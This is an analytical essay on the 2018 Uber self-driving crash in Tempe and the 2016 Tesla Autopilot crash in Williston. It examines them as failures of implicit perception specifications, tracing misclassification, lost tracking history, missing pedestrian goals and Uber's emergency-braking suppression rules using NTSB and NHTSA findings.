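# The fatal Uber (2018) and Tesla Autopilot (2016) crashes as failures of implicit perception specifications

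## What is an implicit perception specification, and how can a crash expose one?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had installed its own experimental driving system in the vehicle, a Volvo XC90. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. She spent much of the approach looking down toward where she had put her phone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

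Two years earlier, on May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S ran into the side of a semitrailer on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The truck was turning left across the Tesla's lanes. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown (EHS Today, 2017), died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance package, was steering and controlling the speed, which was 74 mph just before impact. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the car nor the driver braked.

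Investigators found no mechanical fault that could explain either crash. They also concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe, and that the sight lines at Williston gave each driver up to about ten seconds to react. Since both vehicles were in working order and an attentive person could have seen what they hit, the crashes raise the question of what anyone had required the vehicles to recognize.

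### From the sensors to the brakes

Before a vehicle can brake for an obstacle, its software must complete a series of steps, each of which the NTSB described for Uber's system. The test vehicle carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The lidar had a range of just over 100 meters. At 45 mph, the top speed Uber allowed in Tempe, a car covers about 20 meters each second, so an object at the edge of that range is about five seconds away.

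The software first detects an object by identifying some of the sensor returns as coming from it. It then tracks the object by linking successive detections, and calculates its heading and speed from the stored positions, which make up its tracking history. Next, classification assigns the object to a class. Uber's system had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and a class called "other" for unknown objects. Path prediction combines the tracking history with a goal, which is a destination or direction that the system assumes based on the object's class. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. Finally, planning compares the predicted paths with the self-driving car's own path and changes the car's speed or steering if they cross.

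A mistake early in this chain can cause a failure several steps later. If the system misclassifies an object, it may also infer the wrong goal and predict a path that doesn't cross the car's. Even a planner that works perfectly would then not brake. In Tempe, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her or predicted her path correctly.

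In the Tesla crash, the relevant function was automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent. Its forward radar and camera had to agree on a target before the car would brake, according to *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of a defect investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The two vehicles also differed in how much of the driving they were meant to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Autopilot with its steering function on is Level 2, which means the system steers and controls speed while a human must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upward, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. NTSB classified Uber's developmental ADS as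 intended for Level 4, where the finished system would need no human to take over.

A table in ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), makes the driver responsible for detecting and responding to objects and events at Level 2, and the system responsible from Level 3 on. Under this division, a Level 2 system that misses a trailer has not failed at its assigned task, whereas a Level 4 system that misses a pedestrian has. But Uber's system was unfinished, and Uber relied on its operator to catch errors. In practice, both designs depended on a person to cover whatever the perception system missed.

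Both systems had a written operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which an automated function is designed to work. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". Uber confined its Tempe tests to routes it had mapped in advance, excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, and allowed driving at any hour. The Uber crash could happen within those limits because an ODD sets where and when a system may run but doesn't list what it has to recognize there.

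### What counts as an object?

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check whether a given behavior complies. Part of the specification for a whole vehicle is easy to write and agree on: the vehicle must not hit solid objects.

But perception software receives only laser returns, radar echoes and pixel values, and the sentence gives no rule for which patterns of these must count as a solid object. A person, an overhead sign and a plastic bag in the wind all produce such patterns. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable and probably dangerous, so developers also work to reduce false alarms. NHTSA noted that object classification in the Tesla and in comparable cars was meant to avoid braking for false targets. Something other than the sentence therefore has to determine which patterns count as objects.

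*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) considers whether engineers can fully specify what machine learning in cars should do. ISO 26262, the older standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, is based on the assumption that developers can fully specify each software component and check it against that specification. Developers can state a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" completely and trace it to the harm it should prevent. But recognizing a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people need examples as well as rules to define such categories. If so, learning from examples may be the only workable method, and the lack of a full written definition is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

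An implicit perception specification is what a perception system is in effect required to recognize, as determined by its data, classes and assumed scenarios rather than by a written requirement.

A photo app that learned what a dog is from thousands of pictures of dogs standing on lawns may not recognize a dog curled up in a laundry basket, even though nobody wrote that a dog must be upright and outdoors. A complete specification would be a condition on every possible pair of sensor input and output. A training set is a finite list of such pairs. It doesn't define the correct output for any other input, so the model's output there depends on how it happens to generalize. Salay and colleagues call a training set used in place of a specification "necessarily incomplete" and add that it may contain too few of the cases that matter most for safety, since those are often rare. In the Williston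 crash, the training data were images of the rear ends of vehicles, and the Tesla encountered the side of a trailer.

The second filler is the object taxonomy, the fixed list of classes to which the system can assign a detected object, along with the behavior it expects of each class. A self-service checkout that lists only apples, pears and lemons forces a customer with a quince to choose the wrong fruit, however careful she is. In a car, a wrong class can also mean a wrong expectation of how the object will move. A woman walking with a bicycle at her side partly fits two of Uber's classes, pedestrian and bicyclist, and the system expected different movements from each.

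The scenarios that designers had in mind and testers tried out can also form part of an implicit specification. If installers test an automatic door by walking straight up to it, it may open for everyone who approaches that way but stay shut for a child who runs along the wall and turns in at the last moment. Public test programs can narrow the range of scenarios considered in the same way. Since the 2010 model year, NHTSA's rating program had tested forward collision warnings in three situations that it lists as rear-end collisions, with the vehicle ahead stopped, moving or slowing down. A manufacturer could do well in all three without considering traffic from the side.

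It is hard to say who first saw training data as a specification. Salay and colleagues stated the idea clearly in 2017, but they credit earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues for observing that ISO 26262 assumes complete specifications and for raising the worry that perception cannot have one. In this literature, a "partial specification" is usually a written rule meant to supplement a training set, not the training set itself. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would let the software reject some false detections. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), defines the term as a formal constraint that all input and output pairs of a function must satisfy. Such a rule is useful because it also covers inputs that nobody collected.

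### A gap or a failure

Not every perception error points to a missing requirement. A specification gap is a situation the vehicle will encounter for which the requirements define no correct behavior, while a performance failure is a wrong output in a situation they do cover. If a developer requires its cars to stop for pedestrians at crosswalks and a car fails to detect one there, that is a performance failure, and the developer needs a better detector. If the developer never specified what the car should do about people who cross elsewhere, a better detector may not help, because the existing one may already meet its requirements.

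ISO makes a similar distinction in ISO 21448, which covers hazards in vehicles where nothing has broken. An "insufficiency of specification" is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behavior under certain conditions. A "performance insufficiency" is a "limitation of the technical capability" that does the same, such as a sensor's limited range. In one of the standard's examples, which ISO describes in terms of "specification gaps", a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification never included it. In another, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway, which ISO counts as a performance insufficiency.

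ISO's terms match the first side closely and the second more loosely. A performance insufficiency is a standing limitation of the equipment, known or unknown, while a performance failure is a single wrong output. ISO also lists misclassification by an algorithm as a performance insufficiency, which can mislead, because a system may misclassify an object either because its classifier is poor or because no class on its list fits. The output looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart depends on knowing what the developer had required before the event, which is easier to learn from documents than from sensor logs. ISO's notes extend the term "specification" to requirements derived from analyses and from assumptions about other systems, even where a company would not call these its specification.

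The distinction also determines what testing can reveal. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is right for the job. (ISO 21448 defines validation more measurably, as assurance from examination and tests that the system will meet agreed criteria for acceptable risk, for instance by driving a set number of hours without hazardous behavior.) Verification ought to catch a performance failure, but a system with a specification gap can pass any number of times because there is no requirement for it to violate. Learned components make this worse. Salay and colleagues point out that training is not verification, because the trained model is correct "by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Testing on images held back from the same collection does little to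 help, because anything the collectors never photographed is missing from both the training and test images.

A crash can expose a gap in an implicit perception specification because it can involve a condition that the tests lacked. ISO calls this a "triggering condition", a specific condition of a scenario that activates an insufficiency, which may have gone unnoticed for years. After the crash, investigators have a real situation, a record of what the system did in it, and very little disagreement about what it should have done. They can then work backwards and ask the developer which rule, class or dataset led to that output.

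In hindsight, a critic can write a requirement that would have prevented any given collision and call that requirement missing, which would make every crash a specification gap. The definition prevents this only if one takes the words "a situation the vehicle will meet" seriously. Both crashes pass that test fairly easily, because people do cross city streets between crosswalks, and trucks routinely turn across traffic on roads like US-27A at Williston, which had intersections and private driveways.

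The evidence comes from two federal agencies, the NTSB and NHTSA. The NTSB investigates transportation accidents, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations, but does not assign blame. NHTSA sets federal vehicle safety standards and investigates possible safety defects in vehicles on the road.

Neither NTSB nor NHTSA framed its findings in terms of an implicit specification; the term is an interpretation of what they found. For the Tempe crash, NTSB wrote of the system's "functional limitations" and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. For the Williston crash, it named the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla systems and no incident in which they "did not perform as designed", which answers the verification question of whether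 the systems met their design. To judge whether the design requirements were sufficient, NHTSA mainly compared Tesla with the rest of the industry, and none of the manufacturers it contacted said that their emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic either.

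## Why did the Uber test vehicle in Tempe never predict that the pedestrian would cross?

Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg for 5.6 seconds but never predicted that she would walk across the road. For most of that time it predicted that she would stay where she was or move up the road in the lane beside the car. The rules behind these predictions appear in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page technical report from the investigation, and, with small changes of wording, in NTSB's final accident report. Both accounts depend heavily on Uber. Its self-driving division supplied the recorded data, and the division's chief of staff was one of the three members of the group that produced the technical report.

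### Four classes and the paths they allowed

The system assigned each object a goal based on which of the four classes it was in, then used that goal and the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths. It could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane the goal of continuing with traffic in that lane.

The software assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other". It treated the object's latest position as fixed and ignored the object as a possible obstacle unless that position was directly in the car's path. A lidar can measure which way an object is moving without identifying it, and Uber's system calculated heading and speed as part of tracking. So the NTSB's explanation in a footnote, that the general direction of travel of unknown objects would also have been unknown, doesn't follow.

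The system assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk, so it had no default assumption that the person might cross. If it had continually detected someone and continually classified them as a pedestrian, it might still predict a mid-block crossing by extending their observed velocity forward.

The last rule was that whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's tracking history to generate paths. The new prediction depended on the goal of the new class. If the new class was "other", the object had no goal either, and the system predicted that it would stay put.

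It is more reasonable to assume that a truck will follow its lane than that someone riding or walking beside a bicycle will. In *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets*, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2019) say that pedestrians and bicyclists need special care partly because they are less predictable than motorized traffic. Their method draws the map and the surroundings as a bird's-eye image and trains a neural network to predict movement from it. Uber's 2018 rules, by contrast, could give a bicycle in a travel lane the same goal as a car.

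### From 5.6 seconds to 1.2 seconds before impact

Uber gave the investigators a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor output. The system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. When it first detected Herzberg, the SUV was about 350 feet from her. She was about 10 feet out from the curb of the median, on the left as the car approached.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Reason |
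|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path | First detection; the radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's path | New object for the lidar, with no history and no measurable velocity |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's path | Class changed, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV | Class kept; history and lane goal both used |
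| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left through lane | No history after each change; lane path returns when the class holds |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the SUV's path | Class changed, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Class kept; history and lane goal both used |
| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly in the SUV's path | No history and no goal; the system plans to steer around the object on its right |
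| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's own lane; fully in its path | Class changed, but the system assigns a goal; steering around is no longer possible |

The software first lost information when tracking passed from the radar to the lidar. The radar had already estimated the pedestrian's speed when the lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before impact, roughly 325 feet away, which is about the limit of the lidar's stated range. The software nevertheless treated the lidar's detection as a new object and had no velocity for it. The NTSB mentions a priority scheme that favored some tracking methods over others but doesn't explain how it worked.

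The plan at 1.5 seconds shows the danger of treating a moving person as a fixed object. Passing on the right would have been sensible for a stationary object on the left edge of the lane, but Herzberg was walking from left to right as seen from the car, so the plan would have taken the car toward the place she was about to occupy. Three tenths of a second later, the system calculated that the plan no longer worked.

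In its final prediction, 1.2 seconds before impact, the system placed the pedestrian in the SUV's path, but as a bicycle traveling along the lane rather than crossing it. It recognized an emergency because she was already in front of the car, then withheld braking for a second under a rule Uber had written for such emergencies.

The timeline doesn't fit the stated rules perfectly. When the system newly labeled the pedestrian a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, it predicted a static path, but when it did so again at 1.2 seconds, it immediately assigned a lane goal. NTSB's technical report says the system assigns a newly labeled bicycle the goal of following its lane, while NTSB's final report says only that this goal "could be assigned". Neither report explains why the two predictions differed, and both warn that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those listed. The rules can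 therefore only be used to approximate what the software would have done.

### What each reset erased

A tracker needs at least two positions, and the time between them, to detect sideways motion. Errors in the measured positions matter less when that time is longer.

NTSB's measurements are enough to estimate the walking speed that an unbroken tracking history would have shown for Herzberg. The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a 4-foot bicycle lane took up 31.2 feet, leaving about 20 feet for the left-turn lanes next to the median. Herzberg was 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, so she was about 20 feet from the curb. She had covered roughly 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 6 feet per second, which is a brisk walk.

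At that pace she would need about 2.3 seconds to cross the left through lane and the same to cross the SUV's lane, so she would be in the SUV's lane from about 1.6 seconds before impact until about 0.7 seconds after it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 243 feet away and traveling at 44.8 mph, so it would reach her path about 3.7 seconds later, while she was in its lane. The system recorded her partly in the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is consistent with this estimate.

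A straight line through two positions was therefore enough to predict the collision 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the SUV could have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds under full braking, so the prediction would have come in time. The estimate is rough because the turn lanes were only beginning to form at that point, and a live tracker's positions are noisier than those in an accident report. But an error of a few tenths of a second either way would still have left her predicted position in the car's path.

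Each time the software changed the pedestrian's class, it stopped using her earlier recorded positions to predict her path. It did this 4.2, 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact, and several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. When it predicted at 3.9 seconds that she would travel along the left through lane, it had labeled her a "vehicle" for only 0.3 seconds, during which she had moved less than two feet sideways. At 2.5 seconds, it had labeled her a "bicycle" for a tenth of a second, or about seven inches of walking. Uncertainty about where an object's edges are can easily hide movements that small.

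Unstable labels are a common problem in tracking. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a classifier for roadside lidars that gave 47 of 48 road users the right class for most of the time it tracked them. On one track, it still assigned several classes in turn as its estimate of the object's size grew. The paper suggests giving the classifier more memory, so that the most probable class over the whole track takes priority over the latest one.

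Classification errors can also disrupt other trackers. According to *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024), some published trackers, such as ByteTrack and GHOST, follow objects only within a single class, so a misjudged class can easily interrupt the tracking. The paper proposes linking detections regardless of class and then giving the whole track its most frequent label. Uber's software was slightly different because it kept tracking Herzberg until the crash and dropped her tracking history only when it generated paths.

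A majority vote of this kind would have steadied the label in Tempe, but the label would still have been wrong because the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

### If the label had stayed the same

Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, attribute the failed prediction to the resets, because the system lost the information about the pedestrian's path each time it changed her class. This explanation is accurate but incomplete. Under the rules as NTSB described them, whether a steady label would have solved the problem depends on which label it was.

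Suppose the system had classified her as a vehicle throughout. It would have given her the goal of following whichever lane she was in, first a left-turn lane and then the left through lane. Her history would have shown steady movement to the right. The software combined history with the goal, though NTSB doesn't say how it weighted them, so it might have predicted something like a lane change. But the rules didn't give a vehicle the goal of traveling straight across the road. At 3.9 seconds, with a little history, the system actually predicted that she would continue up the left through lane.

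The crash data provide a partial test of whether a constant "bicycle" label would have led the system to predict the crossing. The system kept that label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, longer than any other label that came with a goal, while Herzberg walked about six feet toward the SUV's lane. The NTSB's timeline records every change in the predicted path and shows none between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds, so the system kept predicting that she would travel along the left through lane. More than a second of unbroken history wasn't enough to overcome the lane goal. A longer history might have been, but by then the car was 1.5 seconds from impact.

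If the system had classified the pedestrian as "other" throughout, it would have predicted that she would stay still at each new position, however long her tracking history grew. It would have treated her as an obstacle only when she entered the SUV's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. The system did classify her as "other" and treat her as static from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact.

If the system had consistently labeled her a pedestrian, it could have extrapolated from her observed velocity and predicted that she would cross. Of the four labels, this is the only one for which NTSB describes such a path, and it says only that the software might have predicted one. Her pace seems to have been steady, which is the easiest case to extrapolate. If the label had held from 5.2 seconds before impact, the software would have had more than a second of sideways movement to use by the time she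 stepped into the left through lane.

NTSB's final report gives three reasons for the wrong prediction: the system could not identify her as a pedestrian, did not use the history of objects whose class had changed, and could not assign her the goal of jaywalking. The report does not specify how much each one mattered.

Giving pedestrians a goal of crossing midblock would probably not have helped Herzberg on its own, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Keeping her motion history across changes of class would have helped more, since the system would then have had up to four seconds of her sideways motion to use when it labeled her a vehicle or a bicycle. That might still not have been enough. The lane goal would still have favored a path along the road, and the system would still have treated her as static whenever it labeled her "other", unless Uber changed that rule as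 well. Of the three repairs, only correct and stable classification could plausibly have produced a crossing path on its own.

The missing goal is the best known of the three faults, but taken separately it mattered least in this collision. Fortune (2019), for instance, quoted the NTSB's statement that the design included no consideration for jaywalking pedestrians. The omission was real, and it reveals a good deal about Uber's assumptions.

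### Which part was a failure and which a gap

The wrong classification of Herzberg, a pedestrian, was a performance failure, because Uber's system had a class for pedestrians and could detect and identify them.

The label "bicyclist" was understandable because the pedestrian had a bicycle. But for about 3.3 of the 5.6 seconds, the system classified her as a vehicle or "other", or switched between the two. Those labels are wrong under any sensible definition of the classes.

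The evidence suggests that the system could recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks, although one sentence in both NTSB reports, taken literally, implies that it couldn't. The sentence, which differs slightly between the reports, states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But both reports also describe a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been pointless if the system could never recognize one there. In its analysis, NTSB also writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them an inherent goal of jaywalking.

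The literal reading still appears in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which quotes an account that the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker". Uber's system had no jaywalker class and didn't need one. Jaywalking is something a pedestrian does, so in Uber's design it belonged in the list of goals. The account conflates the classifier's wrong answers with the omission of jaywalking from that list, two faults that need separate fixes.

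The missing goal was a specification gap, because people cross roads between crosswalks and Uber's design assigned them no expected behavior when they did. The fallback, which extended a person's observed velocity, only partly filled this gap because the person had to be moving already. It could not predict that someone standing at the curb was about to step out.

The rule about tracking history is harder to classify because the software followed it exactly. But the rule left out the case where an object crosses the road while the system is unsure what it is. The design allowed the system to treat such an object only as static or as following its lane, and neither was correct. Uncertainty about an object's class is not unusual. The NTSB calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system and argues that developers should anticipate such limitations and add further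 layers of protection.

Uber's design made the prediction of a person's path depend on a classifier that must never waver, and Uber had specified nothing sensible for the moments when it did. If the classifier had worked, the fallback would probably have predicted the crossing, but that is a weak defense of the design. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a "cascade of poor design decisions". "Cascade" fits the path-prediction rules well, since each was tolerable only while the step before it worked.

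### 50,000 runs on the same route

Uber's unwritten assumption is harder to excuse because the company could have known that it was false. By the time of the crash, its test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator that night had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber also trained its operators on a closed course, using motorized dummies to teach them to watch for jaywalkers as well as people on crosswalks. NTSB reports in its description of the training that operators "routinely" encountered jaywalking pedestrians while testing in autonomous mode, but in its analysis that they encountered people crossing midblock "occasionally". Both statements come from interviews, and NTSB gives no count. The omission looks more negligent if the encounters were routine, but the situation was foreseeable either way, because even one encounter in every thousand runs would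 have meant 50 on this route alone.

The site gave some reason to expect pedestrians to cross there. An X-shaped strip of red brick that looked like a footpath ran across the 71-foot median, and four signs directed people to use the crosswalk instead of crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and the next was 2,700 feet to the south. After the crash, the city replaced the brick with rocks that are hard to walk on.

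Foot traffic there was light. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of the road, compared with an average of 16,800 northbound vehicles a day, and a musical event nearby probably raised the count. The record for the previous ten years listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch. Someone looking only at this block could have judged that pedestrians rarely crossed, but Uber was writing rules for software it tested in five cities.

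Herzberg's illegal crossing does little to justify a design that left out jaywalkers. Arizona law forbids pedestrians to cross between adjacent signalized intersections except in a marked crosswalk, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway, including one who is crossing illegally. Leaving out jaywalkers also ignores most of the danger to pedestrians. In a statement attached to the accident report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, away from crosswalks.

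Uber's training course required operators to expect jaywalkers, but Uber did not apply that requirement to its path prediction software, which assumed that pedestrians would not jaywalk.

Uber's extensive earlier testing did not expose the contradiction. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving test vehicles in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. NTSB doesn't explain why encounters with jaywalkers ended without a collision. Operators may have taken over, or the pedestrians may have waited for the car to pass. The velocity fallback may also have worked whenever the system classified someone steadily. If it did, each success would have made the missing goal harder to notice, because a car that slowed for jaywalkers would have appeared to have a rule for them.

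Uber's operators could report such problems on a tablet by marking an unusual action by the system, such as a wrong reaction to a situation it should have been able to handle. But to use that category well, an operator had to know what the system was supposed to handle, and it is not clear that anyone had decided whether that included a person crossing midblock.

### The repair and Uber's own test of it

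Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. When NTSB's documents became public in November 2019, Uber said it regretted the crash and had made critical safety improvements, Fortune reported. Two of the changes concerned path prediction. The system now uses all of an object's previous positions to generate paths, even if the object's class changes. It can also give a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road midblock.

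Both changes directly address the specification gaps. The first is more general because it applies to any object the classifier gets wrong, while the second applies only to people the system recognizes as pedestrians. The NTSB's technical report lists the first under path prediction, and the second appears only in the final report. The NTSB also notes that Uber had been planning technical changes before the crash but doesn't identify them, so some of this work may already have been under way.

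When the NTSB asked about the effect of the changes, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the company, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car did not hit her.

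The result is plausible, since a prediction at that distance leaves ample room to stop. But it is limited evidence for the repair. Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes, and engineers who know exactly which case their software must pass can usually make it pass. NTSB reports no results for other pedestrians, other roads or objects of uncertain class. The September version also included changes that NTSB doesn't list, and the replay doesn't separate the effects of the various changes.

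The replay is also a limited test of the new rules because the new software classified Herzberg correctly before it braked. With a stable, correct label, even the old rules might have projected her path from her velocity and predicted that she would cross. The replay shows that better classification, perhaps with help from the new rules, would have prevented the crash. It doesn't show what the repaired software would do with a person it kept mistaking for a vehicle, the case the retained history was supposed to cover. Early road testing was unlikely to settle this for the speeds Uber had allowed in Tempe, because when the company resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

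## What did Uber's emergency braking rules assume about false alarms and the operator?

Uber's software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the SUV hit Elaine Herzberg but didn't brake hard. The SUV slowed from 43 to 39 mph in that time only because its route called for a right turn at the next intersection. The software had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. Uber's requirements for what its perception software had to recognize were largely implicit, but its emergency rules were explicit and numerical, and the software followed them.

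### One second without braking

Uber limited how hard its software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² (0.71 g). Jerk, the rate at which deceleration increases, could not exceed 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking Uber allowed. According to the NTSB, Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit.

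When the software detected an emergency, it withheld any planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

If the hazard remained after one second and the operator had not acted, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still avoid the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

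An emergency was by definition a case that the permitted braking couldn't resolve, and a second later a car at 45 mph would be about 20 meters closer. The software could therefore brake hard only if the situation had improved during that second, for example because the other road user had moved away or the software had revised its prediction. For an obstacle that stayed in the lane, the rules as NTSB describes them always led to the alert and the gradual slowdown.

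In Tempe, the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert then sounded, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automated system off. Because of a slight communication delay, the data don't show whether the gradual slowdown had started by then. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why most alarms would be false

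Uber told NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, which could cause the car to make unnecessary extreme maneuvers. This was a reasonable concern, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had run into the back of Uber's test car. (NTSB doesn't say whether hard braking played a part in any of them.)

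False alarms are a serious problem even for accurate software because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a test car encounters 100,000 objects and only one requires emergency braking. If the software always recognizes the real hazard and raises a false alarm for one in every 1,000 harmless objects, it will produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 99 percent of its alarms will be false. If engineers then cut the false alarm rate to a tenth of that, about 10 of every 11 alarms will still be false.

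More generally, let *b* be the share of objects that are real hazards, *s* the share of those hazards that the software catches, and *f* the share of harmless objects that trigger an alarm. The probability that an alarm is true is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If *b* is much smaller than *f*, this is close to *sb*/*f*, which is small even if the software catches every hazard. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) likewise argues that, because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of the alarms given to human drivers will be real, even if the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

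Waiting a second can help because many false detections are brief. If nine out of ten false alarms in the example disappeared within a second, the car would brake for 10 of them instead of 100. The pause also gives a real situation time to resolve itself, as when a pedestrian stops at the edge of the lane. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use "unnecessary alarm" for an alarm in a situation that the algorithm judges hazardous but the driver does not. They reserve "false alarm" for activations that correspond to no threat. Uber's pause could filter out both kinds, but it also delayed the response to every real hazard by a second.

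The proportion of false alarms also doesn't settle whether a car should brake, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. If a needless hard stop does one unit of harm and failing to brake for a real hazard does 1,000, then braking for all 101 alarms in the example does 100 units of harm, while ignoring them all does 1,000. These numbers are invented too, and a different ratio could reverse the result. But justifying a decision to withhold braking requires some such comparison, and NTSB's reports don't mention one by Uber.

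Uber's reason explains the pause, but not why the operator heard nothing when the pause began, since a chime isn't an extreme maneuver. Frequent chimes do have a drawback. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, notes that earlier warnings give drivers more time to respond but are more often unnecessary, and that frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust in the system. Still, a false chime does far less harm than a false emergency stop, so it would make sense to set a lower threshold for the chime.

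The risk of false alarms makes it harder to justify the rule against emergency braking when braking could only make a crash less severe. By the time that rule applied, the software had checked the hazard for a second and still detected it, so a false alarm was less likely. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable in a system under development, where errors are expected. It objected more strongly to combining that delay with a rule that allowed emergency braking only if it would prevent the crash, which removed protection when it was most needed.

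### How much road was left

Under its braking limits, the SUV would have needed about 42 meters to stop from 44.7 mph (20 meters per second). This distance and those below are calculated from the speeds and limits in NTSB's report; NTSB did not publish them. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking would take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². In that time the SUV would cover about 25.7 meters and slow to 15.1 meters per second. Stopping from there at a constant 7 m/s² would take another 16.3 meters. At its original speed, the SUV would travel the full 42 meters in about 2.1 seconds.

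Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 48 meters from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. If the software had predicted then that Herzberg would cross rather than continue along the next lane, the car could have stopped in time within Uber's own limits. The situation wouldn't have counted as an emergency, so the software's braking suppression would not have applied.

The perception errors and the braking rules made each other worse. Late recognition turned a situation that ordinary firm braking could have handled into an emergency, and Uber's rules restricted the car's braking more in an emergency. Some emergencies come from events nobody can foresee, such as a pedestrian darting out from behind an obstruction. Others arise because the perception system has tracked a pedestrian for several seconds but misinterpreted her movements. Uber's rules treated both kinds the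 same way.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 meters remained. Tempe police determined that the SUV could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which is well above Uber's limit. From 43 mph, ideal braking at 0.92 g takes about 21 meters, and that leaves out the time brakes need to build up force. At that speed, every tenth of a second of delay uses up almost two meters, so a collision was by then close to unavoidable. Its severity was not, as the same kind of calculation shows:

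| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowing for the turn (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³, with no suppression | 35 mph |
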